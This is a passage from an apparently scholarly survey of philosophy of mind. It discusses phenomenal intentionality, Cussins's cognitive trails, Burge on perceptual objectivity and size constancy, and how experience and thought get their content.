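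Opponents reply that mental images and feelings could account for these differences. Mendelovici suggests a case in which the images and feelings would be the same. A thousand-sided figure and a million-sided figure both look like circles, and one person could use the word "megagon" for the first while another uses it for the second. If there is still a difference in what it is like for them to think about their figures, it probably comes from the thoughts. But the two sides disagree about whether there is such a difference. Wilson reports thinking that George Bush was president while having images of a speech on television, and then thinking it again with "nothing" of the kind. This is evidence against the claim that each content has exactly one phenomenal character. A grounding theorist can accept Wilson's report, because several characters might ground the same content.

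Even if thoughts about rabbits have a character of their own, it is hard to see how something a person feels while adding 2 and 3 could settle what she ought to answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs she will never think of. The argument also implies dualism about consciousness, as Adam Pautz points out, which many of its supporters may not want. If the physical facts leave content open and phenomenal character settles it, then the physical facts leave phenomenal character open too. A physicalist therefore has reason to reject one of the premises.

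Loar, Mendelovici and David Bourget believe in phenomenal intentionality but think that what it is like to have a thought is too sparse to fix all of its content. The experience-based account is compatible with this view, since it requires only that perception have content of its own. But it then needs another explanation of how a thought about charge or addition gets its content.

### Loar on purporting to refer

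Loar thinks that causal and social relations determine what our thoughts refer to, but that intentionality is internal. To see how both could be true, suppose that an experimenter shows someone a series of indistinguishable lemons, one at a time and always in the same light. Each time, she thinks, "That's yellow." Afterwards the experimenter tells her that some of the lemons were hallucinations. In a natural sense, all of her thoughts presented their objects in the same way, even those that had no object.

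Her experiences can't have had a lemon in common. Nor did they share the thought that she was seeing some lemon or other, because each time she was thinking of *that* one. Loar answers that each experience purported to refer. It was directed as if at a particular object, whether or not there was one, and this directedness was part of what the experience was like.

Her experience makes her thought directed, but which lemon she was thinking of, if any, depends on how that experience was caused. Light travelled from a particular lemon to her eyes and caused the experience in the normal way. If the experimenter had put an indistinguishable lemon in its place, she would have thought of that one instead, with the same directedness.

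An externalist will accept much of this but object that the experience does more than point. It presents something as yellow, round and over there, so it has to refer at least to those properties, and on the externalist's view it can do so only through external relations. Loar therefore extends the idea from objects to kinds and properties. Suppose that a woman can recognise a species of elm by sight without knowing its name, and wonders whether there are trees of *that kind* in Philadelphia. On a planet with different trees that look the same, a thinker with the same recognitional concept would be thinking of a different kind. The woman might even be wrong that the trees she recognises are all of one kind. In each case the concept purports to refer to a kind, and external relations settle which kind, if any, it refers to.

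He then makes the same claim about spatial concepts, and here he expects every externalist to disagree. Concepts such as *curved* and *between* seem to depend partly on pointing, in sight or touch, to a relation "of that general sort". What someone points to in this way depends on what she sees or touches. The brain in a vat doesn't see or touch anything, so its concepts don't refer to spatial relations, even though they are directed in the same way as ours.

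The thinker's internal states still matter to reference because they determine which external relations count. Her concept of the elm depends on her own perceptual contact with the trees, while other concepts depend on what other people mean. If the seven-year-old is prepared to let her teacher correct her about what lightning is, that willingness to defer is part of how she thinks, and because of it expert usage helps determine what she refers to.

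This division between directedness and reference is attractive, but it doesn't explain how the felt character of the child's experience could by itself give the experience an accuracy condition. On Loar's view, what it is like for her to see the flash makes her experience directed, while reference and truth conditions depend on external relations. Her experience has an accuracy condition only once those relations have settled what "bright" and "up there" pick out. The brain in the vat has an experience with the same directedness, but it is unclear what would have to be true for that experience to be accurate.

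Horgan and Tienson claim more for phenomenal character. If two people look at different barns and each says, "That's an old barn," their statements have different truth conditions in one sense but share a narrow truth condition, which is that the speaker is looking at a real barn and it is old. Experience and thought carry presuppositions about what there is, and things in the environment either satisfy them or don't. Suppose that on a distant planet the furry creatures that meow are robots. The people there have thoughts like ours about a kind of furry, meowing creature, but robots satisfy their presuppositions. So when they think that cats are animals, they are wrong and we are right. Nothing satisfies the presuppositions of an isolated mind, so its thoughts don't refer to any kind.

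On this view, what the experience is like must by itself determine what would count as furry, crooked or in front of the thinker. Loar denies that it does, at least for spatial properties. If he is right, the experience-based account does not get an accuracy condition from phenomenal character alone.

Farkas and Pitt think that all these authors concede too much to externalism. In Farkas's view, phenomenal intentionality is all that a theory of intentionality needs, so there is no reason to add externally determined reference, truth conditions or wide content. Suppose that the seven-year-old and her duplicate on the distant planet each have a brother called Bob, and each thinks that Bob is happy. Their thoughts seem to differ in content because different boys make them true. A theorist who wants only narrow content can say that the girls' thoughts have the same content, and that this content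 takes the thinker's context into account:

content(*w*, *c*) = true if and only if the person called "Bob" in context *c* is happy in world *w*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this version too simple, but it shows how the strategy works. Pitt (2024) gives detailed internalist treatments of names and of words like "I" and "here". But the context still has to contain one boy and not the other, and whatever connects the girl with her context is not part of the felt character of her thought. Farkas and Pitt may be right that we shouldn't call this connection content, but we still have to describe it to explain how her thought is about her own brother.

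### How other thoughts get their content

According to the moderate form, intentional states without phenomenal content of their own get their content at least partly from states that have it. Its defenders have proposed several ways this could happen.

John Searle argues that an unconscious state can be intentional only if it is a disposition to produce conscious states. He observes that every intentional state represents its object under some aspect, as when someone thinks of a man as Superman and not as Clark Kent, and he argues that no unconscious physical or functional fact could determine that aspect. His view fits the sleeping girl's belief quite well, since she would consciously think that grass is green if someone woke her and asked. But it fits other cases badly, such as Christopher Peacocke's example of someone who sincerely thinks non-sexist thoughts but behaves in clearly sexist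 ways. This person seems to have sexist beliefs that he is not disposed to think consciously. Searle's view also implies that most of the unconscious states in cognitive science, such as those that represent grammatical structure, are not intentional, because they could never become conscious.

Loar appeals to connections between concepts, and Horgan and Tienson also think some states get their content from their functional relations to phenomenal states. Loar's example is Fiona, who insists that a woman can become a mother by adopting a child and caring for it. We can't define her concept of a mother using only concepts of what she can recognise by sight or touch, because the definition would need *child*, *female* and *raising*, which can't be defined that way either. Her concept gets its content from its place among these others, and the network is connected at many points to what she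 can perceive, so she doesn't need any single experience that shows her what a mother is. This is the most promising proposal for a concept such as charge, but much of the explanation comes from connections that a tracking theorist can also use.

According to Kriegel, an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The content is derived from the interpreter's conscious states, though the interpreter need not exist. She is perfectly rational and knows all the facts, phenomenal and non-phenomenal, except those about the derived contents themselves. An advantage of this account is that it covers beliefs and unconscious processing in the same way. But an ideal interpreter presumably has reasons for ascribing one content rather than another, and those reasons may already fix the content without her.

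Pautz avoids this difficulty by replacing Kriegel's interpreter with facts about rationality. On his account, a person's sensory experiences, together with the causal roles of her internal states, determine what it would be rational for her to believe. These facts determine the narrow contents of her beliefs, while causal relations to the environment determine the wide contents. The proposal depends on the claim that experience makes some beliefs rational. Wilfrid Sellars's objection to the given casts doubt on whether experience without concepts can do this.

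Mendelovici (2019), in *Immediate and Reflective Senses*, thinks we have confused two things that someone's "conception" of an object could be. The immediate sense of a thought is what the thinker is aware of as she has it. Its reflective sense is how she would understand its object if she stopped to reflect. The two clearly differ for large numbers. Someone thinking about 8,346,182 is mostly aware of the numeral and perhaps a rough idea of its size, but on reflection she understands that she is thinking of a number, not a string of digits. Differences in immediate sense explain why it is obvious that 70 × 100 = 7000, but much less obvious that 1000110 × 1100100 = 1101101011000, which is the same equation in binary.

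In simple perception the two senses usually coincide. If someone sees a shape she has no concept for, what she is aware of is all she understands about it. The two senses can differ when she has a theory. An apple may look to her as if it has a simple red quality all over its surface, although on reflection she takes redness to be a disposition to cause certain experiences.

The distinction helps explain thoughts about electric charge. The schoolgirl's immediate sense may be no more than the word and a picture of little spheres with plus signs, while her reflective sense is what she would say about charge if asked. Mendelovici doesn't think the felt character of a thought is rich enough to capture everything we ordinarily take the thought to be about. She therefore allows a derived kind of mental representation, which she does not count as genuine intentionality. This lets her keep the strong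 form of the theory, but she must then say that much of what we understand about charge is not, strictly speaking, the intentional content of our thoughts about it.

### Ott's problem

Suppose Jane rests her hand on a mossy boulder. Ott asks what makes her experience about anything at all and, separately, what makes it about the boulder rather than the waterfall. He thinks that even if the experience's phenomenal character answers the first question, philosophers who ground content in phenomenal character have said almost nothing about the second. They have rejected the usual answers, such as causation and biological function, because these are external relations. Ott argues that if content comes from the nature of the experience, the relation between the experience and the boulder has to follow from what each is like in itself. That one thing has more mass than another follows from what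 the two things are like, but a signal's relation to its cause does not, since either could be almost anything.

Someone might answer that the experience represents the boulder because it is true of the boulder. Ott replies that this fails when Jane makes a mistake. If the boulder has no moss, her thought that it is mossy is false, but it is still about that boulder. We need to know what connects part of her thought with the boulder before we can say that the whole thought is false of it.

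Pautz and Bourget reply that consciousness is already a relation to things outside the mind, namely abstract properties or propositions. On this view, experiencing the flash is standing in a certain relation to brightness and to a place. This would explain how people can hallucinate, since the properties exist even when nothing nearby has them. But being related to the property of brightness does not by itself relate someone to any particular flash, and it may be no easier to understand how a brain is related to an abstract property than how it represents a flash.

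Mendelovici denies that intentionality must involve a relation to the outside world. She considers it a substantive further question whether intentionality provides such a relation, by itself or with help from something else. This removes the objection that phenomenal states can't be intentional without one. But an account that aims to explain how thought relates to things like lightning and charge must still provide that explanation.

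Ott himself proposes that an experience represents what it resembles. On this view, when Jane looks at a black cube, her experience has a shape, though not in the way a physical thing has one, and this shape resembles the cube's. He admits that the metaphysics is obscure, and he invites readers who can't accept it to treat his paper as an argument against the phenomenal intentionality theory. Among the familiar objections he answers are that many things resemble each other without representing each other, and that resemblance is symmetrical, so the cube also resembles Jane's experience but doesn't represent it. He replies to both that resemblance settles only what a state represents, and that something else makes the state a representation.

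It is less clear that resemblance can pick out one particular cube. Jane's experience resembles every black cube of that size. Ott points out that she also sees the floor and whatever surrounds the cube, and that her experience continues over time, so few scenes will match all of it. But sometimes more than one could. If there were two identical rooms, each with a black cube, she would presumably be seeing the cube in front of her, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning the light that travels from it to her eyes.

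Colour is a further difficulty, because if nothing has the simple red quality that apples seem to have, then nothing resembles that aspect of the experience. Ott says that an experience misrepresents an object by resembling it in only some respects. He can therefore say that Jane gets the apple's shape right and its colour wrong, but his account doesn't explain how her experience represents the colour at all.

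Loar would reject the demand that creates the problem, because he doesn't expect phenomenal character to fix reference by itself. He can therefore use the causal relation that picks out Jane's cube. Ott objects that external relations would deprive phenomenal character of its explanatory power. This is largely true for reference, but Loar wanted phenomenal character to explain directedness, and the objection doesn't affect that part of his explanation.

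### Thinking about what does not exist

Kriegel thinks that the absence of a relation is an advantage. He argues that these three claims can't all be true:

1. People can represent things that do not exist.
2. Nobody can stand in a relation to something that does not exist.
3. Representing something consists at least partly in standing in a relation to it.

Kriegel rejects the third claim, that representing something involves a relation to it. On his view, to represent Bigfoot is to represent in a certain way, "Bigfoot-wise", and he suggests that this way of representing is a phenomenal property. He thinks tracking theories are committed to the third claim because they identify representing with some natural relation. Pautz and Bourget also believe in phenomenal intentionality, but they think intentionality is a relation.

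Brandl replies that an information-based theory doesn't need the third claim either. It needs only the narrower claim that perceiving or remembering something involves a relation that transmits information from it, and it can attribute thoughts of Bigfoot to further cognitive functions. For example, a girl who has seen apes and read stories could put together a thought of him. To rule this out, Kriegel has to assume that representation starts from consciousness.

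Brandl thinks Lowe's argument begs the question by assuming that all thinking takes place from a perspective, which consists in how things appear to a subject. A tracking theorist can answer that public languages carry contents that don't depend on any one person's perspective, but Brandl thinks this answer is no more neutral than Lowe's argument. His criticism of both authors seems fair, although it doesn't show in any detail how the further cognitive functions work.

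### How character might become content

Reductive versions have to explain how phenomenal character that is not initially about anything comes to be about something. Lowe suggests that this happens through learning. Children learn to identify and recognise the objects in their perceptual field, and how they conceive of those objects is bound up with how the objects appear to them. As Brandl reads Lowe, an experience gets its intentional content when the child comes to conceive of objects in a certain way.

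This creates a difficulty about order, besides the question of whether the learning causes the content or partly constitutes it. If the child's experience has no content until she conceives of objects, her first concepts can't get their content from it. Lowe's account would then suit a conceptualist better than someone who believes in nonconceptual content. It might still work if the child could learn to perceive objects without acquiring concepts of them. But Lowe says she learns from how objects appear to her, and that already sounds like a description of content.

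On Farkas's view, experience seems to be of objects because of how its qualities cohere and respond to movement and inquiry. She holds that a single felt quality points to nothing beyond itself, just as a pain doesn't on some accounts. Ott compares this proposal with Descartes's story about an infant who twists about at random, trying to get hold of what feels good and avoid what feels bad, and only then discovers that the things she pursues exist outside her.

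In the child's case, a very bright flash may leave an afterimage that moves with her gaze. The window frame instead slides to the left of her visual field when she turns her head to the right, comes back when she turns back, and feels solid where it looks solid. Each patch of colour may be about nothing by itself, but the frame, unlike the afterimage, has a place in a stable order. These connections hold among experiences, so a brain in a vat could have them too, and the explanation doesn't depend on external relations.

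The flash is over before she can turn her head. If it looks as though it is in the sky, this must be because of how the rest of her experience is ordered, perhaps because she has learned how longer-lasting lights behave. Her experience then represents a flash at a distance only against the background of many other experiences, and a creature that had only this experience would not see anything as being anywhere.

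Ott uses this organisation to explain why an experience is a representation at all, and resemblance to explain what it represents. But the organisation may not be enough to explain even why an experience is a representation. Sensations could follow one another regularly, and change predictably whenever the child moved, without seeming to her to be of anything. Farkas needs to explain why this regularity amounts to the appearance of a window frame that stays where it is when the child looks away. Tyler Burge objects to any attempt to construct the perception of an independent world from sensations and their regularities.

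## How experience comes to present an independent world

The window frame, unlike the afterimage, has a stable place in the order of the child's experience. But that order could guide her actions without presenting the frame as something that is still there when she looks away. She might reach in the right direction only because reaching that way has worked before, much as people scratch an itch without thinking that it exists when nobody feels it.

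Objectivity means representing things as having properties independent of one's own states and viewpoint. Experience without it could still be useful. Ron Chrisley describes an infant who can represent a glass in front of her, and her mother behind her when she hears her mother's voice, but can't represent the glass as being behind her. Hutto uses the example to illustrate content that presents the world without presenting it as independent of the subject. Chrisley has also used a neural network to model how objectivity might develop.

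The child has to get beyond this to think about lightning and charge, which exist whether or not anyone notices them. Adrian Cussins tries to explain how she could do so by starting from abilities that do not presuppose objectivity. Tyler Burge thinks no such explanation is necessary, because perception is objective from the start.

### "It is raining here"

Peter Strawson described a way of speaking between merely reacting to the world and talking about objects. A feature-placing sentence, such as "it is raining here", indicates that a feature is present without picking out a thing that has it. We can ask how many rainstorms there were, but not how many rains, because the meaning of "rain" doesn't settle where one ends and another begins. Strawson also imagined children playing a game in which they respond to the presence of cat, or to signs of cat, without thinking of any particular cat,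 so it makes no sense to them to ask whether this is the same cat as yesterday's.

Strawson thought that identifying a particular thing involves the possibility of finding the same one again. If someone sees a cat, looks away and then sees the same cat, it must have existed while she wasn't looking. This is why the ability to re-identify things matters so much to objectivity.

Cussins (1992), in *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity*, applies Strawson's idea to experience. He imagines a marine animal that can only swim forwards and backwards, and only registers whether the water in front of or behind it is warm or cold, and bubbly or clear. "In front" gets all its significance from its connection with swimming forwards, and does not identify a place the animal could return to. Cussins concludes that the animal's states have assent conditions (circumstances in which it responds in a certain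 way) but no truth conditions.

One of his reasons is that feature-placing leaves no room for contradiction. "Wet here and wet not here" can be acceptable if "here" only indicates a general area, since the area may have both wet and dry patches. To contradict ourselves, we have to say that a definite region is both wet and not wet. Gareth Evans made a similar point about rabbits. Suppose several brown rabbits sit with their white tails touching, so that the tails form a white patch as big as a rabbit. There is white and there is rabbit in the same spot, but there is no white rabbit. Someone who denies that there is a white rabbit must be sensitive to where each rabbit stops. In Evans's view, this sensitivity is what entitles us to interpret her as talking about things and their properties.

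Cussins may move too quickly from the animal's lack of contradictions to its lack of accuracy conditions. If a damaged receptor makes the animal respond to cold water as if the water were warm, the animal seems to have got something wrong. Cussins can answer that only we, with our idea of a definite place, can describe the mistake. But the small child could not describe her mistake about a reflected headlight either, and her experience was still inaccurate.

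### Evans on knowing which object

Evans set a demanding standard for thought, the generality constraint. Someone who thinks that John is happy uses two separate abilities, one for thinking of John and one for thinking of a person as happy. If she can also think that Harry is friendly, no lack of concepts can prevent her from thinking that John is friendly or that Harry is happy. In general,

if someone can think *Fa* and *Gb*, she has the concepts needed to think *Ga* and *Fb*.

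Chrisley's infant does not meet this condition. She can represent a glass, and she can represent something as behind her, but she can't represent a glass as behind her. Her ability to represent the glass depends on having it in front of her.

Evans also accepted Russell's principle that a person can't make a judgement about an object without knowing which object she is judging about. He took this to mean that she must be able to distinguish it from everything else, for instance by perceiving it, being able to recognise it, or knowing something true only of it. In one of his examples, a person once saw two indistinguishable steel balls rotating about the same point, and now believes nothing about one that she doesn't believe about the other. She can't think of just one of them, even though each ball helped to cause her memory.

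Cussins agrees that generality is a clear standard of objectivity, but he objects that it comes from the theory of thought. On the Fregean view, anyone who understands a predicate knows what it would be for any object to satisfy it, even one she could never name. If an infant's experience represents things only to the extent that it approximates this standard, then thought explains experience. Someone who wants experience to explain thought needs a standard that experience itself can provide.

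### Cussins's theory of cognitive trails

Cussins considers a person who sees that a coffee mug is full. Developing a suggestion of Evans's, Cussins specifies the content of her perception by her abilities to grasp the mug, follow it as it moves, and respond to changes in it. Normally we would specify the content by what it is about, which is the mug and its being full. She has these abilities as a kind of practical knowledge, without thinking about them, just as most people know how to raise their left hand to a point a few inches above their right ear but would find it hard to describe the movement. Whether the mug is full still depends on the mug and not on her abilities. Her abilities specify only how the mug figures in her experience.

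Cussins thinks that if she had only these abilities, she would not yet experience the mug as an object. She would only be aware of how to move in response to changes nearby. Something available only to her, and only from where she is now, would not be an object. There would be no subject either, because she would have no basis for thinking of herself as one thing among others.

He therefore needs a way to measure how far an ability depends on the creature's particular position, and he takes it from navigation. Suppose that an animal emerges from a manhole somewhere in a territory, so that it has no idea how it got there. Its zone of competence is the set of starting points from which it can reach a certain goal in reasonable time without searching everywhere. Then

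PD ratio = area of the zone of competence / area of the whole territory.

"PD" stands for perspective-dependence, although a higher ratio means that the animal depends less on its perspective. For example, an animal might live in a square territory with sides of 100 metres and recognise things up to 20 metres away. If it can reach the goal only when it perceives the goal from its starting point, the ratio is π × 20² / 100², or about 0.13. If it learns to use a landmark 20 metres from the goal, the ratio rises only to about 0.20, because the circles around the goal and the landmark overlap. An animal with a ratio of 1 can reach the goal from anywhere in the territory.

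Cussins then applies this measure to experience. A cognitive trail is a coordination of sensing and acting, such as reaching for a mug and closing one's hand around it. He thinks a trail belongs to the environment as much as to the person, as a path across a field does. Trails intersect where one activity makes another easier to begin. For example, someone pressing on a stone reaches a point where she could easily grasp it, and someone grasping it reaches a point where she could pick it up. When enough trails cross, a creature can find its way around a region of experience from any point within it, and the region begins to function as a single object.

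Being able to identify a place in more than one way also makes it possible to be wrong about that place. Suppose that a creature has an experience that we would express as "that place has a thick, leafy wood", but the wood is not there. If the creature can identify the place only by its leafy look, it has failed to pick out any place, so it has not made a mistake about one. If it can also identify the place by the damp, brown ground, it can have the right place in mind and be wrong about the wood.

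Cussins rejects the view that an experience is objective when its PD ratio is 1, because this would bring generality back as an ideal that experience can only approximate, and because a high ratio does not determine what a creature is representing. For example, people can recognise and adopt many contorted postures, but they have no words for most of them, and nothing determines whether such a posture counts as one property or several.

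Cussins therefore adds a second dimension, stabilization, in which a whole network of trails is treated as a unit. He takes the idea from Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science. For example, users of early Kodak cameras did their own coating and developing, whereas the later automatic model had more parts but worked as one sealed box. Words can unify experience in a similar way. Someone might understand that John is angry by imagining him quivering, and that Jill is angry by imagining her smouldering for days. The word "angry" joins these different regions of experience into one property that John and Jill share.

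Understanding a sentence sometimes requires revising a stable concept. Cussins met a young Frenchman who said that his girlfriend, in her early twenties, was training to be a judge. Cussins thought of judges as mature people with long careers behind them, so he told the man that he must have the wrong word. When he learned that people in France can train to be judges, he revised his concept and could see how she might become a judge like his cousin Harry. Cussins proposes to measure stabilization as the ratio of the number of sentences that someone understands without such a revision to the number that require one. But he wants the measure to run from 0 to 1, so it has to be the first group's share of the total.

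Something can be high on one dimension and low on the other. The word "pain" is stable, but nobody else can approach a person's pain from another side, while the contorted postures have a high PD ratio and little stability. Thoughts that satisfy the generality constraint are high on both. Cussins identifies objectivity with moving between the two dimensions in the right way, by building trails, stabilizing them, and opening them up again when circumstances change. If the child calls every sudden flash "lightning," she has to do something like this when she encounters a camera flash.

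Cussins says he wants only to show that a theory of this sort is possible. He does not argue against theories that start from thought, or claim to have worked out his own in detail. But even the possibility is open to doubt. Salmon rely largely on smell for long stretches of their journey back to the stream where they hatched. A fish that just swam towards the stronger smell might reach its stream from almost anywhere, and so have a high PD ratio, without representing anything beyond the smell at its nose. Cussins could reply that his trails run through experience rather than water, but then he would need to explain what makes the experience represent something.

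### Hutto's objection and his alternative

Hutto agrees with Cussins that truth and reference can't be the starting point, but he doesn't see how experience alone could ground the content needed to explain an objective view of the world. He thinks a state can be correct or incorrect without presenting anything as independent of the subject.

On Hutto's own account, correctness comes from biological function, as with the bee's dance. Jerry Fodor had objected that the small dark things moving past frogs where they evolved were mostly flies, so natural selection can't determine whether a frog's state is about flies or about small dark things. Hutto replies that the mechanism spread because it fed frogs, which makes catching flies its function. But he concedes that "fly" is our description and that the frog has no such concept. He prefers Mark Rowlands's suggestion about rattlesnakes, that the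 content is closer to "eatability, there!". This resembles feature-placing, except that biological function supplies a standard of correctness.

For Hutto, truth and objectivity come in only with concepts, and here he draws on Donald Davidson. Davidson held that objective thought requires a concept of objectivity, which a creature can have only if it communicates with others. If that is right, an infant who can't yet speak can respond correctly to the world but can't represent it as independent of her. Hutto's objection to Cussins is good, but his own account relies on biological function at the first stage and language at the second, so it doesn't help someone who wants to begin with experience.

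### Burge against individual representationalism

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that perception requires much less than philosophers have supposed. He rejects individual representationalism, the view that an individual can't objectively represent the physical world unless she can also represent some of the conditions that make this possible. According to one version, she must first represent something more basic, such as Russell's sense data, and then construct physical objects from it. According to the other, which Burge attributes to Strawson, Evans, Quine and Davidson, she needs general knowledge, for example of what makes a body the same one over time, or of the difference between how things seem and how they are. Infants and most animals would not meet either requirement.

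Burge distinguishes representing something that is independent of the mind from representing it *as* independent of the mind. Only the second requires a concept of mind. The child can see the window frame as square and at a certain distance without any idea that the frame is distinct from her experience. Her visual system separates the frame from its effects on her eyes according to principles that neither she nor her visual system represents. Burge compares this to the way the solar system conforms to Kepler's laws without representing them.

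Cussins is not exactly an individual representationalist, since his marine animal need not represent any conditions of objectivity. But he thinks the representation of objects must be built out of something that falls short of representing objects, which Burge denies about perception.

### Size constancy

Perceptual constancy is the capacity to represent a property as the same although the stimulation of the senses changes a great deal. Size is a good example. An object of width *S*, seen straight on at distance *D*, takes up a visual angle

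θ = 2 arctan(*S* / 2*D*).

A cube 30 centimetres wide at a distance of 1 metre and a cube 90 centimetres wide at 3 metres both take up about 17 degrees. They therefore produce retinal images of the same size, and the image alone doesn't settle how big the cube is. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem. In a simplified model, the visual system solves it in three steps:

1. It registers the visual angle.
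2. It estimates the distance from other signals, such as how far the eyes turn inwards to look at the cube.
3. It combines the two, in effect calculating *S* = 2*D* tan(θ/2).

If the smaller cube moves from 1 metre to 3 metres away, its visual angle shrinks from 17 degrees to about 6, but the calculated size is still 30 centimetres. If the distance estimate is wrong, the size estimate will be wrong too. In an Ames room, for example, the distorted shape makes two equally tall people at different distances seem equally far away, so they appear to have very different heights.

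Burge thinks constancy explains why perceptions can be accurate or inaccurate and pains can't. The output of size constancy attributes a size to something in the environment, which either has that size or doesn't. He takes constancy to be sufficient for perception and conjectures that it is also necessary.

Burge also denies that accuracy reduces to biological function. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done". An animal might do better if its predator detector went off too often, even though each false alarm misrepresents what is there.

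### Frogs, babies and cubes

Research by David Ingle and others showed that a frog's snapping depends on the real size of the object it sees. Frogs usually ignore a large, distant object that produces a small spot on the retina, but they snap at a small, close object that produces a large spot. Neurologists had earlier thought that certain retinal cells, which respond to small dark spots moving across the retina, were almost solely responsible for the snapping, but these findings showed that this explanation was too simple.

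T. G. R. Bower tested size constancy in babies about two months old in the 1960s. He trained them to turn their heads when they saw a 30-centimetre cube 1 metre away, and rewarded them with an adult who popped up and played peek-a-boo. He then counted how often they turned their heads for this cube and for three other combinations of size and distance:

| Cube | Distance | Visual angle | Responses |
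|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 1 m | 17° | 98 |
| 30 cm | 3 m | 6° | 58 |
| 90 cm | 1 m | 48° | 54 |
| 90 cm | 3 m | 17° | 22 |

The large cube at 3 metres got the fewest responses, but it should have got as many as the original if the babies had relied on the retinal image. They seem to have noticed that both its size and its distance were different.

In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues reported two experiments with newborns. In the first, the babies' preferences between objects depended only on the size of the retinal image. In the second, each baby first saw one cube several times at different distances, to get used to the changes in its image. She then saw a cube of about 5 centimetres about 30 centimetres away, and one of about 10 centimetres about 60 centimetres away, so the two images were the same size. The babies strongly preferred to look at the cube whose real size was new to them.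 So they could apparently perceive real size, although the first experiment shows that it doesn't always determine where they look.

These results fit Burge's view well. Newborns have no language, and they are unlikely to have general principles for re-identifying bodies. But the cubes were in plain view, so the experiments don't show that babies take things to exist when nobody sees them. Baillargeon's drawbridge experiment is better evidence of that, since the object was out of sight when the screen seemed to pass through it. Elizabeth Spelke argued that apprehending objects is a cognitive act that begins where perception ends, but Burge thinks that perception can represent bodies by itself. To do so, it must pick out a three-dimensional figure from its background, represent the figure as cohesive and bounded, and track it over time. It doesn't have to be able to track the figure behind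 other things.

Burge does not count every impressive ability as perception of the relevant property. Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity*, reports that infants of six or seven months can tell groups of 16 items from groups of 8. Their success depends on the ratio between the groups, here 2 to 1, and Burge concludes that they represent approximate magnitudes, not numbers. He also denies that the salmon perceives by smell, because he finds no constancy in the way it follows its stream. Coliva doubts this, since the salmon seems to treat a smell as the same while the stimulation changes.

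### Whether constancy is enough

In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher draw on the philosopher John Haugeland to argue that constancy is not enough for representation. They compare it with shivering, which has the function of indicating that a mammal's body temperature has dropped too far and can go wrong if something else sets it off. Burge would not call shivering a representation. Size constancy has the function of indicating something further away, but Adams and Maher ask why that distance should make it a representation.

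Burge answers that constancy mechanisms distinguish something like reality from appearance. Adams and Maher reply that they distinguish only a distant thing from a nearby one. A retinal image is as real as the cube that causes it, and it isn't an appearance, because it doesn't represent anything. This seems right. Their example of the sphere is less convincing. They point out that a sphere's retinal image stays the same from every angle, yet people can surely represent spheres. But the image changes with distance, and Burge can say that what matters is the capacity to cope with variation, whether or not a particular object requires it.

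Burge also answers that vision science needs the notion of accuracy to explain illusions, while a scientist can explain shivering by its causes and biological functions. His case then depends on how scientists explain things, and Coliva suspects that their practice may not fully support him. As Burge acknowledges, they often use the word "representation" for states without accuracy conditions. The predator detector doesn't help him here, because a mechanism for shivering might also serve an animal well by going off too early. Mere sensation can therefore also be useful without being a reliable indicator.

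Adams and Maher's second argument is that a system genuinely represents something only if it can change its own behaviour when it is inaccurate. A window that someone says should be shut falls short of a norm but can't do anything about it, whereas a person who tells himself to shut his mouth can. Constancy mechanisms can't correct themselves in this way. Even when they work well, their size estimates are regularly wrong because the size of the retinal image still influences them, and the mechanisms have no means of responding to this error.

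This condition seems too strong for a single mechanism. Someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion can't make them look equal, but her experience is still inaccurate. Adams and Maher require only that the mechanism belong to a larger system that can correct errors, and a person who measures lines is such a system. But if the accuracy of her experience depends on her ability to correct her judgements, perception depends on thought. They try to avoid this by citing vervet monkeys, which may punish their young for giving an alarm call when there is no predator. The evidence for this punishment is disputed, and it would in any case correct the call rather than the perception. A young vervet that gives the eagle call for a harmless bird may have seen the bird's size, shape and position perfectly well.

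Adams and Maher have shown that Burge does not explain why constancy should create a standard of accuracy, but it doesn't follow that the standard has to come from an ability to correct oneself. Burge might accept that he hasn't explained this, because he regards representation as a basic notion in psychology that needs no explanation in other terms. This will disappoint someone who wants to know where intentionality comes from.

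### From perceiving a thing to thinking about it

Coliva finds Burge's distinction between perception and sensation convincing, but thinks that he misreads Evans. Evans's generality constraint and his requirement to know which object one is thinking of were conditions on thought, so he did not need to deny that a creature that fails to meet them could perceptually discriminate particular things. Evidence about newborns and frogs therefore doesn't refute these conditions. Burge's criticism applies better to Evans's claim that a creature that can't think has no conscious experience.

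Coliva also points out that Burge says little about how perception leads to thought. Burge holds that a perception has a part that picks out a particular thing and a part that attributes something to it, but that its content is more like a map drawn from the perceiver's position than like a proposition. In a thought, the thinker can detach the attribute from the thing in front of her and use it in inferences about other things. Burge says that thought gets its reference to perceived things from perception, but Coliva doesn't see how something like a map could become part of a proposition.

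A related problem is which attributes perception can represent. Burge's examples include shape, colour, motion and spatial relations, and possibly food and danger. A child looking at an orange would then perceive a small, round, orange-coloured object, which could also be a ball or a candle. We still need to explain how she comes to see or judge that it is an orange.

### What is left to construct

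If Burge is right, an infant doesn't have to construct the perception of a window frame from sensations, so Farkas's explanation in terms of order among felt qualities isn't needed for that purpose. Experience can then be accurate or inaccurate before the child can think, as the experience-based account requires. The child's experience of the frame may well have phenomenal character, but on Burge's view that isn't what makes it an experience of a frame, because purely qualitative aspects of experience don't in themselves represent anything. He tells Muñoz-Suárez that two people could both see a fire engine as red although red looks different to each of them, because the colour they see it as having depends on patterns of causal relations to the environment. He also allows that perception can be unconscious.

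The constructive project still has to explain how we get from perception to thought, and parts of Cussins's theory may be more useful for this than for explaining perception. His examples of anger and of the French judge are about concepts. They describe how someone brings different experiences under one word and revises her understanding when it no longer fits. He could start from perceived things and drop the claim that trails produce objects, but he would then give up his ambition to explain how mind and world become distinct.

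This leaves much about the child's first thoughts about lightning unexplained. Burge's perceptual attributes apply only to what she perceives or seems to perceive. When she thinks that there was no lightning yesterday, she has no flash in front of her to attribute anything to. She has to be able to use *lightning* apart from any particular flash, and to think of a night sky that was there, and dark, while she was asleep.

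## How theories refer to what no one has experienced

A girl who slept through last night can still think about the sky that was over her house while she slept. She can describe it by relating it to things she has perceived, such as this house and this morning. Bertrand Russell held that people use descriptions like this to think about things they have not experienced.

### Acquaintance and description

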